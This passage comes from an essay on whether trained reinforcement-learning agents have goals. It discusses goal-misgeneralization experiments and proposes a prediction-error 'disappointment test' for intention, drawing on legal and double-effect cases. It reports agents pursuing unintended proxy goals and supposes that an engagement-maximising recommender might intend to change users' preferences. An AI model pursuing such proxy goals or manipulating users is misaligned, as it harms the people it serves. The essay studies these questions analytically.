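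They then looked at a layer in the middle of the network, which holds 128 grids of numbers that work roughly like maps of the maze. In 11 of these grids, high numbers marked the location of the cheese. The researchers replaced the numbers in those grids with numbers from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

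Mini and colleagues call these patterns goal representations, but most of their edits seem to change something more like a belief. If someone tells Nora that the tea is in a different cupboard, she goes to that cupboard, but her desire for tea stays the same. Likewise, an agent that heads for the place marked in an edited grid behaves as if the cheese were there. In another experiment, the researchers calculated the difference in the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracted it. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, but often behaved as if it had not seen any. Adding the difference a second time did not make it any keener. An edit would be much better evidence of something like a desire if the agent could still detect the cheese but became indifferent to it or avoided it.

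Still, this network resembles a creature with beliefs and desires more than the coffee robot does. The coffee robot would keep pressing a disconnected button, whereas the maze agent contains a record of where the cheese is, and changing that record changes its route through mazes it has never seen. On the theory that desire is a disposition to do what one believes will bring something about, the maze agent has at least the right kind of structure for desire.

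### Later experiments

Recent work has reproduced goal misgeneralization in new environments and begun to explain when it happens. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training methods. The standard one maximises average reward across many levels. If the coin is somewhere unusual in one level out of 1,000, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.1% of its average reward, so training does little to change its behaviour. The other method minimises the agent's worst regret, where regret is the gap between the reward it gets in a level and the most it could have got there. In the unusual level, the agent gets no reward, so its regret is as large as possible.

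The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can persist when training comes close to the best average reward, but not when it comes close to the lowest worst-case regret. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than the standard method, though they did not always find the policy the theory describes. Two agents with the same reward function can therefore pursue different things because their training weighted rare levels differently.

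The largest study so far is by Brown and Young (2026), *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 298 agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two goals in succession. The researchers then put pairs of objects in new mazes, 276 pairs in all, and recorded which object each agent reached first over 100 episodes per pair.

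Nothing in training told the agents how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

If A scores one point more than B, the agent chooses A 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the agent must choose A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A. The researchers calculated each agent's scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object it would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time.

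The scores depended on all of an agent's training. After an agent had trained on a second goal, features of the first goal kept some of their appeal. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became stronger, and the new feature gained less than it would have alone. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's score is the sum of its features' scores, and training raises the scores of the current goal's features until they reach a fixed total. In a simplified version, suppose the total is 4, all scores start at 0, and any increase is divided equally between colour and shape.

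| Training | Cross | Red | Black | Red cross | Black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Black cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

In the second stage of the last row, the black cross already has a score of 2 because it is a cross. It needs only 2 more points, so "cross" rises to 3 and "black" to 1, while "red" stays at 2. The simplified agent would then choose a red cross over a black one 73% of the time, even though it had most recently been rewarded for black crosses. The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others, so real agents need not behave exactly this way. But the full model predicts their choices better than a model based only on the latest goal. A model that leaves out the order of training does almost as well as the full model, which suggests that order has a fairly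 small effect.

Coherent choices are some evidence of preferences, since a reward function can represent an agent's goals only if the agent's preferences are consistent. But they may also result from how the network generalises. In the model, training on one object raises the scores of others according to how similarly the network represents them. An agent that picks a black cross over a red ring may have no preference between the two, and may just be treating the cross as the object it was trained to reach.

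The results may also depend on the network and the pictures. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite with an agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training method and one run for each training sequence. They have not yet tested agents that choose by action values, whose behaviour is most closely linked to value.

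### A different desire, an ambiguous one or a habit?

Goal misgeneralization is now well established as a behaviour, at least in small agents and simple games, but it is harder to say what it implies about desire. The CoinRun agent might want to reach the end of the level, have a desire that training never made definite, or just have a habit of moving right.

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were now useless. It also sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. The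 collecting alone might suggest that the agent had come to want keys for their own sake, but its attempts to reach the display suggest that it was attracted to anything that looked like a key more than it was interested in owning keys.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a calculation for distinguishing goals from fixed rules. It compares the probability of an agent's movements if the agent is trying to reach some square of a grid with their probability if it follows a simple rule that maps what it sees to an action. The calculation gave a probability of more than 99.9% that a path to the wrong square came from a goal-directed agent, and about 7% for a path that was mostly random wandering. However, the researchers constructed these paths themselves rather than taking them from trained agents. The result also depends on which rules are included in the comparison. The rules they used could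 respond only to the type of square directly ahead. A rule that could also respond to the agent's position could lead it to the same square every time, and would be harder to distinguish from a goal.

The case for an ambiguous desire starts from the fact, noted in *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, that going to the end of the level and picking up the coin there would both have succeeded in every training level. Suppose Nora has only ever had tea in the garden. If someone serves tea in the kitchen and she still goes out to the garden, she may have wanted the garden all along, or she may have wanted tea in the garden and never had to consider the two separately. An ambiguous desire fits the maze agent better than the CoinRun agent, because the maze agent goes to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others. One could equally say that it has two definite desires and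 that its surroundings determine which is stronger.

Habit is the simplest explanation of the CoinRun agent's behaviour. "It moves right and avoids whatever is in the way" accounts for nearly everything the agent did, which by Bennett's standard leaves little reason to mention a goal. The permeable wall supports this reading, since an agent that wanted to reach the end of the level might be expected to stop at the wall. Someone who thinks the agent did want to reach the end could answer that the end is further on once the wall lets the agent through. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports signs of internal plans in an agent trained with model-free methods, so such training may produce more than habits.

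Testing the agent on different levels could separate these readings. If the agent started on the right and the recognisable end of the level was on the left, an agent that wanted to reach the end would go left, while one with a habit of running right would run into the nearest wall. A level with a dead end would show whether the agent turns back to find another way round. A test for an ambiguous desire could put the coin and the end of the level in opposite directions and gradually make one harder to reach. An agent that wants only the end should ignore the coin however close it is. One that wants both should switch targets when one becomes hard enough to reach, and the difficulty at which it switches should stay roughly the same when the layout changes.

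In the first of these tests, an agent that has hardly ever needed to go left may fail simply because it can't do it well. The researchers could first train it to move in both directions, but the new levels would also help determine what it pursues, as the 2% of levels with a misplaced coin did. They would have to keep the coin at the end of every practice level, whichever side that was, so that the agent learned to go left without learning to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

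## How does the disappointment test identify an aim?

To find out what the CoinRun agent was after, researchers had to build new levels and watch where it went. With people, it is quicker to ask how they would have reacted if things had turned out differently. The dentist's patient would be glad if the extraction didn't hurt but upset if the toothache came back, which shows that his aim was to end the toothache and the pain of the extraction was a side effect.

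Writers on criminal law have used disappointment as a test of intention. The test might also work for a learning agent, because a value function records how much reward the agent was expecting.

### Kenny's question and Duff's test of failure

Anthony Kenny gives the test in *Intention and Side Effects* (2013), a chapter on the state of mind required for murder. In Ashton's paraphrase, Kenny asks the person who acted whether they would be sorry, or would have failed in their endeavour, if the outcome had not occurred. If so, they intended the outcome.

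Duff's *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990) had already set out a version of the test based on failure alone. Its main example is an English murder case in which Mrs Hyam set fire to Mrs Booth's house to frighten her into leaving town, knowing that someone might die. If the house had not caught fire, or if the fire had not frightened Mrs Booth, the plan would have failed, so Mrs Hyam intended both the fire and the fright. The plan would still have worked if everyone had escaped unhurt, so on Duff's test death and injury were side effects that she foresaw but did not intend.

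The test has to identify intended means as well as ends, but one of Duff's cases seems to show that it doesn't. A man writes to Pat pretending to be a poor widow. Pat sees through the letter but sends him money anyway. He got the money, so his action seems not to have failed, yet he obviously intended to deceive her. Duff replies that we should apply the test from the agent's point of view "at the time of her action". When the man posted the letter, he thought he would get nothing unless Pat believed it, so from his point of view the action would fail if he didn't deceive her.

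Another of Duff's cases shows that someone can be sorry about an outcome without having failed. A teacher gives Pat's essay a failing grade because it deserves one. Pat has annoyed him all term, and he would quite like the grade to hurt her. If she shrugs it off, he may be a little sorry, but his action has not failed, because he has still given the essay the right grade. Duff concludes that he didn't intend to hurt her. Disappointment is closer to being sorry than to having failed, so a test based on disappointment won't always give the same result as Duff's.

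### Applying the question to algorithms

A court can't directly check a defendant's answer to Kenny's question. Ashton quotes the trial judge in *R v Moloney*, who told the jury that they could not open a man's head and look at his intent, and had to infer it from what he did and said. Ashton points out that algorithms are different because people can inspect them.

Ashton takes up Kenny's question in the 2022 journal version of his article on intent in algorithms. He likes it because it asks what would have been the case if one thing had been different, which is a familiar kind of question in the study of causes. He also thinks that one could extract an agent's aims, at least locally, if the agent assigns a value to every state of the world, as he takes reinforcement learning agents to do. (For algorithms without such values, he offers a definition based on what the agent would have chosen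 instead.)

The 2021 preprint of the article shows why Kenny's question is useful. In it, Ashton counts a result as an aim if the agent wants it, or if the agent had another option that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. The second condition is too broad. It implies that the dentist's patient aimed at the pain of an extraction, because he could have stayed at home, which would have been less likely to cause that pain. Kenny's question correctly rules out the pain as an aim, since the patient would not be sorry to avoid it.

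Ashton and Franklin consider a harder case, the model-free agent. They first try Duff's account of intention, which requires that the agent wants an outcome, believes that its action might cause it, and acts because of that belief. They suspect that this stretches the word "belief" too far, since an agent without a model doesn't know what its action will lead to. They admit that it seems contradictory to say such an agent intends outcomes. They suggest that one possible solution is to consider agents with value functions and "use a test for aim based on disappointment".

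The whole proposal is that one sentence. It isn't formalised and doesn't say how to measure disappointment, but it is fairly clear why a value function might help. A model-free robot can't foresee that a door will stay shut. But once it is in front of the shut door, it has an estimate of how much reward to expect from there. An observer can therefore arrange or imagine the failure and see whether the estimate falls.

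### The test as a formula

What follows is a reconstruction of the proposal, not something that Ashton and Franklin wrote down. Take an agent in state s that is about to act, and an outcome that normally follows. Now let the step go as it would without that outcome, so that the agent receives a reward r and ends up in a state s′. The outcome counts as an aim if

r + γV(s′) < V(s).

The prediction error δ is negative when the outcome fails to occur. Here V is the agent's own estimate at the time it acts, which fits Duff's requirement that we judge failure from the agent's point of view.

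The table below shows the results for the coffee robot. The first four rows use the original rewards. In the last row, the buzzer has a reward of −0.2, which lowers the value of the closed door from 0.9 to 0.7.

| What fails to happen | Reward | Discounted new value | Old value | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coffee is missing | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| The door stays shut for good | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
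| The door stays shut, but the robot can try again | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | −0.09 |
| The buzzer is silent, but the door opens | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The costly buzzer is silent, but the door opens | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | +0.2 |

By this test, the coffee and the open door are aims, but the buzzer is not. If the buzzer makes the robot do worse, it is like the pain of the extraction, because the robot does better than expected without it. If the buzzer has no such effect, its absence makes no difference.

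The two results for a shut door differ because of what the robot can expect next. If it can try again, a failed press costs only one step of delay, and the error of −0.09 is the same as the advantage of waiting. For an error of −0.9, the robot must be able to tell that the door will never open, for instance because a shutter comes down and ends the episode. If the door has jammed for good but looks like an ordinary closed door, a robot that has stopped learning still gives it a value of 0.9, so each press produces an error of only −0.09. If the robot kept pressing forever, these small errors, discounted in the usual way, would add up to

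−0.09 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −0.09 × 10 = −0.9.

The total is the same as for the shutter, but the bad news arrives in instalments.

### Long shots and untrained robots

In law, a person can intend an unlikely result. Ashton describes an assassin who shoots from so far away that he will probably miss. If he hits his target, he intended to, because otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. The formula gives the same result if we use only the sign of the error. If the coffee machine works one morning in ten, the open door has a value of 0.1, and a missing coffee gives an error of −0.1. The disappointment is a tenth as large as before, but the error is still negative, so the coffee is still an aim.

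If the machine never works and the robot has learned this, the open door has a value of 0 and the missing coffee gives an error of 0. Duff also thinks that nobody can intend what they believe is impossible. Someone who shoots towards a target he is sure is out of range may be venting his frustration, but he isn't trying to hit it.

A new robot, with all its estimates at 0, gets the same result for a different reason, which is that it hasn't yet learned to expect anything, so a missing coffee can't disappoint it. After two episodes its estimate for the open door is 0.75, and a missing coffee would give an error of −0.75. The reward function is the same throughout, but by this test the robot has an aim only after it has learned something. This counts in the test's favour, since an untrained robot that bumps into the button by chance isn't trying to get coffee.

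### Telling means from ends

The open door passes the test even though the robot needs it only to get to the coffee. That is the right result for a test of intention, because Duff and the English courts both count means as intended. But passing the test does not show whether the robot wants the door open for its own sake.

Suppose that the door stays shut but someone passes the coffee through a hatch, which gives the robot its reward of 1 and ends the episode. The prediction error is then 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = 0.1. This is positive, so the robot is not disappointed that the door stayed shut if it gets the coffee. Now compare a robot that gets an extra reward of 0.5 whenever it opens the door. For this robot, the closed door has a value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so coffee through the hatch gives an error of 1 − 1.4 = −0.4. This robot would be disappointed even though it got the coffee.

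The hatch plays the same role in the robot's case as Pat's unexpected generosity does in the letter writer's. Duff could set Pat's generosity aside by appealing to what the letter writer believed, but a model-free robot has no beliefs about what the door leads to. Whoever applies the test must therefore decide what else changes when the door stays shut. To find out what the robot intends, it is natural to remove the door's opening along with everything that normally follows from it. Removing only the opening tests whether the robot wants the door open for its own sake.

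### Why shaping doesn't change the answer

Potential-based shaping can make it look as if the robot wants an open door and doesn't care about coffee, or the reverse, without changing what the robot should do. The disappointment test is steadier. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step and subtracts the potential Φ from the value of each state. The new prediction error is therefore

[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)].

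The two γΦ(s′) terms cancel, as do the two Φ(s) terms, leaving the original prediction error, r + γV(s′) − V(s).

The cancellation is easy to check in the missing-coffee case. The potential is 0 when the episode ends, so a robot that leaves the open door, D, without coffee gets a reward of 0 − Φ(D).

| Potential at D | Reward for reaching the coffee | Reward if the coffee is missing | V(D) | Prediction error if the coffee is missing |
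|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

In the last row, reaching the coffee brings no reward and the open door has no value, so neither number is evidence that the robot is after coffee. The disappointment test still identifies coffee as the robot's aim, because leaving without it is worse by 1 than the robot expected.

This holds exactly for correct values, and for learned values once they have settled. Early in training, the errors can differ, as they do in the first episode if robots with and without shaping both start with estimates of 0. The size of the error also changes, to −0.5, if the engineer doesn't apply the formula to a missing coffee, so that it earns 0 instead of −0.5 in the middle row, but the coffee still counts as an aim.

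The test's answer can change when an engineer moves reward between the possible results of an action, even if the average reward stays the same. Suppose the coffee machine works on half of all mornings and the robot can't affect which. Normally, coffee earns 1 and no coffee earns 0, so the open door has a value of 0.5 and a missing coffee gives an error of −0.5. If the engineer swaps the rewards, the open door still has a value of 0.5 and the robot has no reason to act differently. But a missing coffee now gives an error of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so the test no longer identifies coffee as an aim. This may well be right, since the second robot is being trained to treat coffee as bad luck. Watching the robot wouldn't reveal this, so the test requires reliable information about the agent's rewards and values.

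### Frustration as an error signal

The computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen, in *Frustration due to reward prediction error*, arrives at much the same quantity from a different question. He wants to know what frustration is. For an agent that plans, he can define it as not reaching a goal. An agent that learns from rewards may have no single goal, so he starts with a simpler quantity:

reward loss = expected reward − obtained reward,

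or 0 if the agent gets more than it expected. This works when the coffee is missing, because the robot expected 1 and got 0. It doesn't work at the closed door. The robot never expected a reward from the step that opens the door, so its reward loss is 0 even if the door stays shut for good.

Hyvärinen therefore uses the prediction error, which can reflect bad news before any reward is due. In his example, a cleaning robot heading to a very dusty room, where it would earn a lot of reward, finds the door locked. He compares this to hearing that an event you were looking forward to has been cancelled. You have not yet missed anything enjoyable, but your expectations have dropped. For the same reason, only the prediction error can show that the coffee robot wants an open door as well as a cup of coffee.

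Comparing an outcome with what the agent expected identifies frustration without requiring a threshold for low value. Hyvärinen objects to defining frustration as being in a state of low value because it is hard to say how low the value must be. A robot whose coffee is at the end of a long corridor starts from a lower value than one standing at an open door, but nothing has gone wrong for the first robot.

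An agent's expectations can also change. Hyvärinen imagines a cleaning robot that spends time in an unusually dusty building and learns to expect that much dust everywhere. Back in an ordinary room, it still finds dust, but less than it expects. A negative error alone doesn't reveal which outcome the agent was after, because the cause may be the end of a run of good luck. To test for an aim, one has to remove a particular outcome and keep everything else as the agent expected.

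### The dip in dopamine

The brain seems to compute something similar. Hyvärinen reports that quick changes in dopamine carry the prediction error, with a brief peak when a reward is larger than expected. Schultz and his colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys trained to press levers for juice. When the juice didn't come, the neurons' activity fell below its usual level at about the time the juice was due.

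This dip corresponds to the robot's error of −1 when the coffee is missing. The neurons have nothing to respond to when the dip occurs, so it makes sense only if the brain was expecting juice then. In principle, an experimenter could run the disappointment test on an animal by withholding one thing at a time and watching for a dip.

According to Hyvärinen, the feeling of pleasure depends mainly on opioids, while dopamine has more to do with learning and choosing actions. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the dip in dopamine as the feeling of disappointment. Hyvärinen still links the prediction error to suffering, but the evidence from dopamine supports only part of that link. It suggests that brains compare outcomes with expectations, as the formula requires, but it doesn't show that every such comparison hurts. It is even weaker evidence about whether anything hurts in a machine.

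### Disappointment without feeling

"Disappointment" may seem the wrong word if the robot feels nothing. One defence is that the error has some of the same functions as disappointment in people. It depends on an expectation, occurs when the result falls short, and during training makes the robot less likely to repeat the action. The defence is weaker after training, when the robot's program no longer computes prediction errors and any disappointment is only a number that an observer could work out.

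Kenny's question is hypothetical. When someone gets what she was after, we can still ask whether she would have been disappointed otherwise. The robot doesn't need to have been disappointed either, but it lacks the feeling she would have had.

This is less of a problem for Duff's version of the test, which depends on whether the agent failed rather than on how it feels. A chess player who loses on purpose to cheer up a child has not failed, whatever he feels, while one who was trying to win has failed even if he doesn't mind losing. If "disappointment" means only that the result fell short of the agent's own estimate, the robot can be disappointed. But as Pat's teacher shows, a result can fall short of an estimate without any action failing, so disappointment in this sense is slightly weaker evidence of an aim than failure in Duff's test.

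The law offers a precedent for this thinner use of a mental word. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never simply described inner mental states. They write that courts in contract, tort, corporate and criminal law infer intent, impute it and sometimes treat it as a fiction, because it helps them allocate blame and manage risk. On their view, a machine without a mind in the ordinary sense could still count as acting with intent.

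The precedent helps justify the word more than it helps establish what the robot wants. A court may have good reasons to treat a company as having intended something, whatever anyone was thinking. But the disappointment test is meant to find out what a particular robot is after, and an aim can be useful to attribute to the robot without being one it has. The word "disappointment" is harmless as long as it means a negative prediction error. Whether such an error is good evidence of an aim depends on how well the test distinguishes aims from other things.

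## When does the disappointment test give the wrong answer?

The buzzer counted as a side effect because the robot's estimate for the open door was the same with or without the sound. But if the buzzer always sounds when the door opens, a robot may learn from the same mornings to expect coffee partly because of the sound, and then a silent buzzer will disappoint it.

### Signs that look like aims

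Suppose the critic estimates the value of the open door by adding up two features, each with its own weight:

V = (weight for "door open") + (weight for "buzzer sounding").

An absent feature adds nothing, and the closed door has a separate estimate of 0.9. Neither this example nor the formula for the test comes from Ashton and Franklin.

Both weights start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. The first coffee produces a prediction error of 1, and the critic adds half of that to the weight of every feature present, so both weights become 0.5. The estimate for the open door with the buzzer sounding is now 1, which is correct, so later coffees don't change either weight. The critic can't learn that only the door matters, because the door has never opened without the buzzer sounding.

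One morning someone disconnects the buzzer. The door opens as usual, the estimate for what the robot now perceives is 0.5, and the prediction error is

0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.45.

The test therefore counts the sound as an aim, even though the coffee is still there. The size of the error also depends on the arbitrary starting weights. If the weight for the door had started at 0.6 instead of 0, the same training would have ended with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the silence would have produced an error of only −0.18. The robot would still behave in the same way.

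The most direct repair is to replace the critic's estimate with the true value of the robot's policy. A robot that always walks through the open door gets its coffee whether or not the buzzer sounds, so the true value is 1 either way and the error is 0. An observer who can't calculate the true value can wait for the episode to finish. The coffee then produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. After discounting, this is 0.45, which exactly cancels the disappointment of the step before. The discounted sum of an episode's errors always equals the return the robot got minus the critic's initial estimate.

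### Whose expectations count?

Using the true value creates another problem, because it can depend on facts that the observer knows and the robot doesn't. Suppose someone removes the coffee machine overnight. The true value of the open door is now 0, so finding no coffee produces an error of 0, and the repaired test implies that the robot wasn't after coffee that morning. The robot's own estimate gives a more sensible error of −1.

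The same difficulty arises in criminal law. In Ashton's variation on the case of a man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money, a law-enforcement agency has sold the man a fake bomb. The bomb can't explode, but he still intends it to, because he believes it might. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), an English court judged intention partly by what a reasonable person would have foreseen. The law soon abandoned this approach because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

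A better repair is to calculate the true value in the environment where the robot learned. The coffee machine was there during training, so its absence still produces an error of −1. The buzzer made no difference there, so its silence produces an error of 0. One reason to use the training environment is Ashton and Franklin's view that an agent's intent should be judged by whatever it used to form its strategy, which for a model-free agent means its training data or the environment that generated the data. The door never opened silently in training, so the observer still has to work out what would have happened if it had.

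Even this repair fails if silence really does predict that there will be no coffee. Suppose one fuse supplies both the buzzer and the coffee machine, and it is blown on one morning in ten throughout training. The door has its own power supply. The open door has a value of 1 when the buzzer sounds and 0 when it is silent. The closed door is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, so a silent buzzer produces an error of −0.81. All these values are correct, but the sound does nothing to produce the coffee.

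People are often in this position. Nora is sorry when her kettle doesn't whistle, because it means the water isn't boiling, but she didn't put the kettle on to hear it whistle. Duff's version of the test handles her case better than Kenny's question about being sorry. The silence is evidence that Nora has failed, but it isn't the failure itself, since she would happily drink tea from a kettle with a broken whistle.

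An observer could make the same distinction for the robot by cutting the buzzer's wire and leaving the fuse alone. The coffee would still arrive, and the robot's return for the whole episode would be 0.9, slightly above the 0.81 it expected. Unlike the disappointment test, this test intervenes on an outcome instead of observing the robot's reaction to it. The reaction alone would mislead the observer, because the robot can't distinguish a cut wire from a blown fuse, so its estimate drops to 0 in both cases.

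The confusion could matter in court. Ashton mentions spoofing, in which a trader misleads the market about supply or demand by placing orders they intend to cancel before anyone accepts them. The disappointment test would check whether a trading program's value estimate falls when someone accepts an order before the program can cancel it. But an honest program's estimate might fall too, because unusually quick acceptance of its offer to buy may be a sign that other traders expect the price to drop.

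### Long shots

The distant assassin, who intends to hit his target no matter how poor his chances are, poses a different problem. Ashton calls him the Cowardly Jackal and takes the example from Alexander and Kessler's *Mens Rea and Inchoate Crimes* (1997).

If a hit has a reward of 1, a miss has a reward of 0 and the shot has a 1% chance of success, then without discounting the value before the shot is 0.01. A miss therefore produces an error of −0.01, which has the right sign but is tiny. When the coffee robot's door stays shut for one extra step, the error is −0.09, so by this measure that short delay is nine times as disappointing as a failed assassination.

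The sign of the error alone was enough for the unreliable coffee machine, but relying on it is risky with learned estimates, which are never exact. An observer might therefore treat errors smaller than 0.001 as noise. Suppose the marksman is a program with a learning rate of 0.5 that has just hit the target for the first time. Its estimate is 0.5, so a miss would produce an error of −0.5. After ten misses in a row, its estimate is about 0.0005, and another miss would produce an error of about −0.0005. The observer would conclude that the program had stopped trying to hit the target, even though it is still firing the same shot.

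A little algebra shows where the problem comes from. Let A be the reward plus discounted value if the outcome occurs, and B the same quantity if it doesn't. If the outcome has probability p, the correct estimate beforehand is

V = pA + (1 − p)B.

The error when the outcome fails to occur is then

B − V = −p(A − B).

So disappointment is the difference the outcome makes, A − B, multiplied by the probability of success. If success was almost certain, disappointment is nearly the full difference, but for a long shot it is only a small fraction of it. The pleasant surprise of success follows the opposite pattern, because it is (1 − p)(A − B), or 0.99 for the marksman.

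The natural fix is to drop the probability and use A − B, the value after success minus the value after failure. For the marksman this is 1 − 0 = 1, the same as for someone firing from a metre away. But this doesn't help with signs of success, such as the buzzer. When the critic splits its estimate between the door and the buzzer, the value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 after a normal opening and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 after a silent one, so the sound still seems to be worth 0.45.

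The repaired test also counts mere wishes as intentions. A robot that has learned that the coffee machine never works can't be disappointed when no coffee comes, but A − B is still 1. The same is true of any windfall. Ashton notes that it would be strange to say that someone intends to win the lottery before buying a ticket, and that a football spectator can't intend a result they can't affect. The test must therefore also require that the agent acted in a way it expected could bring about the outcome.

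Ashton's definition of intent includes such a condition, but the disappointment test was meant for model-free agents, which can't meet that condition in the ordinary sense. An observer can partly make up for this by checking the training record to see whether pressing the button led to coffee more often than waiting did, and whether this is why the robot learned to press it, but this check relies on causal knowledge that the robot lacks and the observer has to supply.

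### Means and ends

The test counts both the open door and the coffee as aims. This suits criminal law because the law treats means as intended. If it didn't, a defendant could admit wanting the money but deny intending to break into the safe.

Ashton and Franklin consider a recommender system, a program that chooses what to show people online. They argue that if a system designed to keep users engaged has to change their preferences to do so, it may intend that change. The disappointment test could support this verdict if the system's value estimate fell when users' preferences stayed the same. A regulator worried about manipulation has good reason to want the change in preferences flagged, even if the system "wants" only engagement.

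To predict the system's behaviour, we need to know whether it changes users' tastes only as a means to engagement or has come to pursue the change for its own sake. In the first case, it should leave alone any users who are already as engaged as they can be. In the second, it will try to change their tastes too. Disappointment at unchanged tastes is compatible with both, so we can't use it to predict which will happen.

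The size of the disappointment also doesn't separate ends from means. The coffee robot's errors of −1 for the missing coffee and −0.9 for a permanently shut door differ only because of the discount factor. Without discounting, both would be −1. Telling the end from the means requires a case like the hatch, which changes two things at once and is no longer a simple question about what would disappoint the robot.

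### The bomber who needs people only to seem dead

Moral philosophers have argued for decades about a similar test in connection with the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine holds that it can be permissible to cause bad effects, even the deaths of innocent people, provided that one doesn't intend them (McMahan 2009, *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*). Applying the doctrine therefore requires a way to tell intended effects from merely foreseen ones.

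The usual example compares two bombers. A strategic bomber destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill people who live nearby. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. Disappointment seems to distinguish the two. The strategic bomber's mission would still succeed if everyone near the factory survived, but the terror bomber's plan would probably fail if her victims survived unhurt.

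Bennett (1980) undermined this contrast in *Morality and Consequences*. The terror bomber needs the civilians to seem dead to the enemy, and only until the war is over. If they then came back to life, her plan would still have worked, and she might be delighted. So by the disappointment test she doesn't intend their deaths. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023) explains that the doctrine is supposed to support the distinction between terror bombing and strategic bombing in humanitarian law, but a sufficiently "sophisticated" terror bomber could describe the deaths as side effects.

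Similarly, suppose a person is standing in the doorway and the coffee robot knocks them over to get past. The robot's state records whether the doorway is clear but not whether anyone is hurt. If the person had rolled aside unharmed, the robot would be in the same state, with the same value, so the error would be 0 and the test counts the injury as a side effect. If the robot had never knocked the person over, the doorway would still be blocked and the error would be negative. The test's answer depends on how we imagine the injury being avoided.

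One response is that some effects are too close to what the agent strictly intends to count as separate. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote an example from Philippa Foot. A large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, the water is rising, and the people trapped behind him have dynamite. Foot thinks it would be ridiculous for them to claim that they wanted only to blow him into small pieces and merely foresaw his death. But she admits that it is hard to say how close is close enough. Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, examines how far the ordinary concept of intention can help with this problem.

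Warren Quinn tried to avoid having to decide whether the terror bomber intends the deaths. On his account, it is enough that she deliberately involves the civilians in something that serves her purpose, and that they are harmed as a result. Fischer and colleagues reply with the story of Jack, who wants to ask Mary out in the library without Sam watching. He lies to Sam about some music at the coffeehouse, Sam drives off to hear it, and a drunk driver kills him on the way. Jack fits Quinn's description, but he is hardly like the bomber. Quinn could require that the harm come from the same aspect of the plan that served the agent's purpose. That would excuse Jack, who only needed Sam out of the library, but it would also excuse the terror bomber, who only needed the civilians to seem dead. Quinn would then face the problem of closeness again.

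The disappointment test gives the right answer about Jack, who would be relieved to hear that Sam had arrived safely. Whether it gives the wrong answer about the bomber depends on what we want to know. The narrow answer seems correct as an account of what she is after, since she would accept a convincing fake, and knowing this would help us predict what she would do if one were available. But if we are deciding whether to hold her responsible for killing people, it would be absurd to let her off because she could have used special effects.

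English law can avoid that result through its rule about virtually certain side effects. Ashton adds a version of the aircraft case in which the bomb is unreliable. When the bomber plants it, the passengers' deaths aren't certain, but they are almost certain if it explodes as he hopes. On Ashton's definition, this is enough for intention in the wider sense. The disappointment test would miss that intention, because the bomber would still have collected the money if all the passengers had survived the explosion. A court that relied on the test would have to ask separately how probable the deaths were if the plan succeeded.

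### Regret

Some terror bombers might hate what they do. *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, an essay on intention and evaluation, argues that such misgivings bear on the bomber's character but don't make the killing permissible. The misgivings also make Kenny's question harder to answer, because a reluctant bomber may be sorry that the civilians died and would also have been sorry, for the sake of the war, if her bombs had frightened nobody.

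A value function works better here than a questionnaire would, because it combines gains and losses into one total. Suppose the coffee robot's door unlocks only when the buzzer sounds, and the sound has a reward of −0.2. The closed door is then worth 0.7. If the buzzer fails for good and the episode ends, the robot avoids the −0.2 but loses the coffee, and the error is −0.7. The test correctly counts the sound as something the robot is trying to produce, even though the sound has a negative reward.

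Regret may also show in what agents would choose, which may be easier to observe than what would disappoint them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* suggests that people who regret causing a harm will be disposed to avoid or reduce it. A strategic bomber who regretted the deaths could attack when the neighbourhood was empty, but a terror bomber couldn't do this without giving up her plan.

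### When nothing computes the error

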